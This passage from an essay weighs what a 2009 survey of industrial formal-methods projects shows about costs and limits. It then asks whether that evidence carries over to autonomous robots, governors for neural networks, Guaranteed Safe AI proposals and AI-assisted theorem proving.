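|---|---|---|
| AAMP5 | 11 of 209 instructions have their specified effect | Interrupts; correct behaviour of the memory interface |
| AAMP-FV | The same for 54 or 57 of 80 instructions | The other instructions; a manufactured chip |
| Line 14 and Roissy | The safety-critical third of the software meets its B specification | Correct requirements; correct translation into running code |
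| Mondex | The design obeys the security policy | That the card's code follows the design |
| Tokeneer | The core code satisfies the generated obligations | Overflow, until the later check; the support software |
| Transputer | The microcode meets a formal version of the arithmetic standard | Translation into assembly code; later changes by hand |

The only two known bugs in the Transputer's floating-point microcode entered after the verified stage. One came from the program that translated the microcode into assembly code, and the other from a change that somebody later made by hand. Extending the proofs to cover these steps would have cost more, so a low cost may simply mean that the proofs covered less of the system.

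These projects do not give a reliable average cost. Their figures are in different units: hours per instruction, person-months of interactive proof, a percentage of an earlier budget, and person-days for a whole system. Converting them to a common unit would not make the average representative, because Woodcock and colleagues chose the projects with an emphasis on "developing verified systems cost-effectively". *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) also presents a range of successful applications.

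Suppose ten companies each spend 300 person-days on a proof and only four finish. A survey of those four would give an average of 300 person-days per verified system, but the ten companies together would have spent 750 for each system verified. Savings are just as hard to average. Richards points out in *Formal Methods at Scale* that when engineers correct a flaw early, nobody can know what it would have cost to find and correct it by traditional means. It might have been a huge sum or almost nothing.

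The survey gives no cost figure for the one clear failure it reports, Rockwell Collins's attempt to use RAISE, which the company paid for before it began work on the AAMP5.

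## Whether the evidence extends to autonomous and AI-enabled systems

People who ask whether formal verification can "scale" may be asking about larger programs, less human effort per line of code, or systems whose correct behaviour is hard to specify. The 2009 survey has some evidence on program size. About ten of its projects had between 100,000 and a million lines of code, although many teams used formal methods on only part of a system. The evidence on human effort comes from the few projects with cost records, in which better tools and reused material reduced the work. The survey has almost no data on systems whose behaviour is hard to specify.

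Some of the surveyed systems acted without a human operator, including the driverless trains in Paris and the Rotterdam storm surge barrier. But engineers had written these systems' decision rules, and a metro train meets far fewer kinds of situation than a car on a public road. A car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians also has a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions.

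### How researchers on autonomous systems use the survey

Woodcock later wrote about robots with Gleirscher and Foster in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018). They use the 2009 survey and Austin and Parkin's questionnaire from the early 1990s as their two large sources on what practitioners see as the benefits of formal methods and the barriers to using them. They then argue that robots and autonomous systems need several formal methods working together.

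Their reason is that one method usually describes only one aspect of a system. Z and B describe how a system's internal state changes, while other notations describe how the system responds to outside events. A robot also has a moving body, which engineers model with differential equations, and it has to deal with uncertainty, which calls for probability.

Suppose one team proves that a robot's controller orders a stop whenever an obstacle is two metres away, and another proves that the brakes can stop the robot within 1.5 metres. If the robot is moving at two metres per second and the order takes 0.3 seconds to reach the brakes, the robot travels 0.6 metres before braking. It needs 2.1 metres in all and hits the obstacle, although both proofs are correct. Integrated formal methods would give the models of the controller and the brakes a shared mathematical meaning, so that a proof about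 the whole robot would have to account for the delay.

Gleirscher and his co-authors propose as a working hypothesis that there is "no stable path to assured autonomy" without such methods. They concede that there is no agreed framework for combining the methods, which are hard to learn even separately, and that a formal model may differ from the real machine in ways engineers cannot control. They also acknowledge that comparative case studies, particularly on robots, are too few to support firm conclusions, and that evidence that formal methods work in practice is generally scarce and often anecdotal.

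Gleirscher and colleagues also repeat a recommendation by Jones and Bonsignour, two specialists in software measurement, to gather better evidence by comparing 20 similar projects, ten with formal methods and ten without. They roughly estimate that 5,000 people worldwide use formal methods regularly, so a survey would need replies from a representative sample of 189 for a margin of error of seven percentage points. The 2009 survey falls well short of both standards.

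The article does not independently confirm the earlier findings. It repeats the argument that formal methods become much cheaper with repeated use, but two of the three sources it cites for this are by Miller of Rockwell Collins. Woodcock, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote the article, and his fellow survey authors Fitzgerald and Larsen commented on drafts.

Other researchers use the survey mainly to show that industry has used formal methods at all. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, reviewed research published between 2007 and 2018. State-transition models accounted for 33 of the 56 system descriptions they counted, and model checkers were the most common means of verification. They found theorem provers much less often, which they attribute to the expertise these tools require. They note that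 robot developers tend to resist formal methods, and cite the 2009 survey for "notable examples of industrial uses". Those examples counter the view that formal methods are purely academic, but they are not evidence that the methods work on robots. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) extends the review to 2024 and considers the role of machine learning.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by Luckcuck (2020), cites the survey twice. One citation is for the claim that formal methods are "effective in real-world situations", which a sample of willing respondents cannot establish. The other is for the statement that formalising requirements was the technique the surveyed projects used most. The survey is better evidence for this statement, which concerns what teams did rather than how well it worked. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable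 Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) also lists the survey among its references, but an engine controller, though safety-critical, is not autonomous in this sense.

### Setting limits on a learned component

Luckcuck recommends using explicit rules for an autonomous system's high-level decisions, because people can inspect and verify them. In one of the paper's examples, researchers translated rules of the air for human pilots into logic, then used a model checker to show that a pilotless aircraft's decision-making program always obeyed them. This is quite close to the work in the 2009 survey, since both the program and the rules were written down.

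Learned components are more difficult, starting with the specification. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, one line of logic is enough. For a network N that detects pedestrians, the equivalent would be:

for every image x, N(x) = "pedestrian" if and only if x shows a pedestrian.

Nobody has a formal definition of the last four words. Researchers can instead try to prove something narrower, for example that small changes to a particular image x do not change the answer:

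for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, N(x′) = N(x).

This captures part of what Luckcuck calls a key correctness property, that a network should not classify two images differently if they look identical to a person. But a network that labelled every image "empty road" would satisfy that property, even though it would be wrong whenever the road was not empty.

Luckcuck's solution is to pair the learned component with a governor, which blocks any output outside a safe range. Developers can specify this range formally and verify the governor against it. Suppose a network chooses a vehicle's speed v, the brakes can slow the vehicle at a rate b, and the nearest obstacle is at a distance d. Ignoring delays, the governor could enforce

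v² / 2b ≤ d.

If b is 4 metres per second squared and d is 8 metres, it would allow a speed of at most 8 metres per second. The proof would hold regardless of the speed the network outputs.

It would also depend on d being right. If a second network measures d and fails to detect a pedestrian, the governor will permit a speed based on the distance to whatever is behind them. Luckcuck acknowledges that such checks assume correct sensors, and recommends adding runtime verification, in which a monitor compares the system's behaviour with its specification during operation. In one published design, a vehicle enters a safe stop mode if another vehicle comes closer than the verified model allowed, but this works only if the monitor detects the other vehicle.

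The 2009 evidence applies best to the governor, which is conventional software and may be fairly small. Many of the surveyed teams also concentrated formal methods on the most critical part of a system. Their experience is relevant to the cost of verifying a governor, but not to how often the network will give it a false distance.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to prove statements about how an AI system affects its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The paper does not cite the 2009 survey.

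For a self-driving car, the specification would contain rules about driving and avoiding harm. The world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. Developers might be able to state what safe driving means for the whole car without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. They could treat the AI system as a black box if the verifier checked every action the system proposed.

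Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by the assurance it could provide. The grades for world models run from having no model, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that researchers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and a proof short enough for a person to read at the top. Only levels 8 to 10 would give strong guarantees.

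They also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the real system will meet the specification. Over 1,000 steps this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof could be flawless in both cases.

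Dalrymple and colleagues' argument about cost resembles the 2009 survey's argument about repeated use. A developer who relies on testing must presumably pay for a full set of tests with every new AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect each further system to cost much less to verify once the specifications and verification methods are in place. If F is the cost of the reusable material and m is the additional cost for each system, the average cost over k systems is F/k + m. Reuse therefore saves a lot only if the reusable material accounts for most of the cost and stays useful for many systems.

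The Rockwell Collins projects offer limited support for this. Reuse saved work there, but only on similar problems with the same tools, and it explained only part of the apparent tenfold saving. Successive AI systems controlling the same electricity grid might be similar enough, because the grid and its safety limits would change slowly. But a more capable system might take actions that the old world model did not cover, and Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every potential effect relevant to safety. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. Developers might then have to incur part of F again with each generation.

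### The dispute over modelling the physical world

The critic Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough world models. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from among the proposal's authors, quotes his view that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers obtained a guarantee that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the spacecraft would land or that no transistor would fail. Hall made much the same point about proofs and real machines in 1990.

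Dickson adds that a physical model needs detailed data about the starting state of whatever it represents. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would struggle to confirm that the machine they received matched the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The reply suggests cryptographic methods to link a proof to a particular system, but agrees that the hardware would also have to be trustworthy.

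The reply accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model has to be sound and need not be exact. Every statement in a sound model is true, though the model may leave much undetermined. If one of those statements is that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can use that limit in a proof without predicting the temperature itself. They would also need less complete data about the starting conditions.

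The two sides also disagree about DNA synthesis machines. Dickson does not expect provably safe machines, since predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the human body. According to the reply, it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, so a gene for a toxin, for example, would need a different specification.

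A model can be useful without being exact. Luckcuck, for example, cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But a guarantee requires more. If the model assumes that the temperature cannot exceed 50 degrees, somebody has to establish that through physics and measurement, because the verifier cannot. More cautious assumptions make a model easier to trust but can make the system useless. A model in which any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment is probably sound, but a car that had to be safe under it would hardly move through a city.

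The reply also relies on a runtime monitor that switches to a simpler backup controller when observations depart from the model. Developers would then only have to prove, perhaps just a few steps ahead, that the advanced controller stays within reach of a state from which the backup can recover. This seems well suited to a train, which can usually stop. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be unsafe, so the backup has to be able to drive.

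The dispute is partly about how much the proposal promises. Dickson understood its supporters to be claiming failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied in a comment that the approach does not rely on this, and that a safety specification can include probabilities of harm. Martinez Suñe also limited the proposal's scope, describing it as unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and better suited to electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. These areas are closer to the engineered systems in the 2009 survey, so the survey's evidence is more relevant to this narrower version.

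### What cheaper proofs would change

Kleppmann (2025), *Prediction*, argues that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software development. The essay is mainly about cost, and its example of the traditional cost is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for the theorem prover Isabelle, or about half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for every line of code.

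The core of Tokeneer, the access-control system that Praxis redeveloped, was slightly larger than the seL4 kernel, but its proofs took only about 26 person-days. The seL4 proof took about 170 times as much effort, assuming 220 working days a year. Much of the difference is presumably because the seL4 proof covers everything in the kernel's functional specification, while Praxis proved a more limited set of obligations.

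Kleppmann thinks language models are well suited to writing proofs because a small, trustworthy program can check the result. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. When the essay appeared in December 2025, a human specialist still had to guide the work, but Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 they certified a 17-million-line proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Anthropic's AI, Claude.

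Such results make it much more plausible that AI can take over long proofs about programs, although a mathematical proof does not show how much effort verifying a typical program would take. Gleirscher and colleagues quote an estimate that Windows 7 contained about 32,000 algorithms suitable for proof, and that proving them would take one engineer 36 years at four proofs a day. They note that this assumes mostly manual work. If proof were automatic, such an estimate would no longer be a reason to leave most of a large program unverified.

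Teams could also prove properties that they now omit, and repeat the proofs after every change. Praxis might have checked Tokeneer for overflow from the start, and Inmos might have caught the fault introduced by hand into the Transputer's verified microcode. The 2009 figures would then be a poor guide to future costs, because they reflect the time human specialists spent using the provers of that period.

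How much a company would save depends on how much of its budget went on proof. For seL4, the saving could be very large. On the AAMP5 processor, building reusable proof material and proving the instructions took 480 of 3,390 hours, so eliminating both would have saved only 14% of the time. For Tokeneer, the saving would have been about 10% of the recorded effort. The AAMP5 and Tokeneer teams both spent much more time on specification and design than on proof.

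Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty would move to writing the specification. The developers of a new program must decide what it should do, whereas the Riemann hypothesis has been a definite mathematical statement since 1859. Britain's Health and Safety Executive attributed 44% of the incidents it studied to errors in specification, according to Gleirscher and colleagues. Proving that code meets a mistaken specification would not have prevented any of these. AI could help by translating between ordinary and formal language, as Kleppmann suggests, or by producing examples that reveal gaps in the rules. People would still have to judge whether the specification described what they wanted.

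AI could also help engineers write world models, and the reply to Dickson relies heavily on this. It also calls for models that people can audit, so that the AI's mistakes do not pass into the guarantee. Auditors would need both a readable model and measurements of the real system, and faster proofs do not supply the measurements. For the pedestrian detector, a faster prover might establish that small changes to an image do not affect the answer for much larger networks and many more images, but it would still accept the network that labels every image "empty road".
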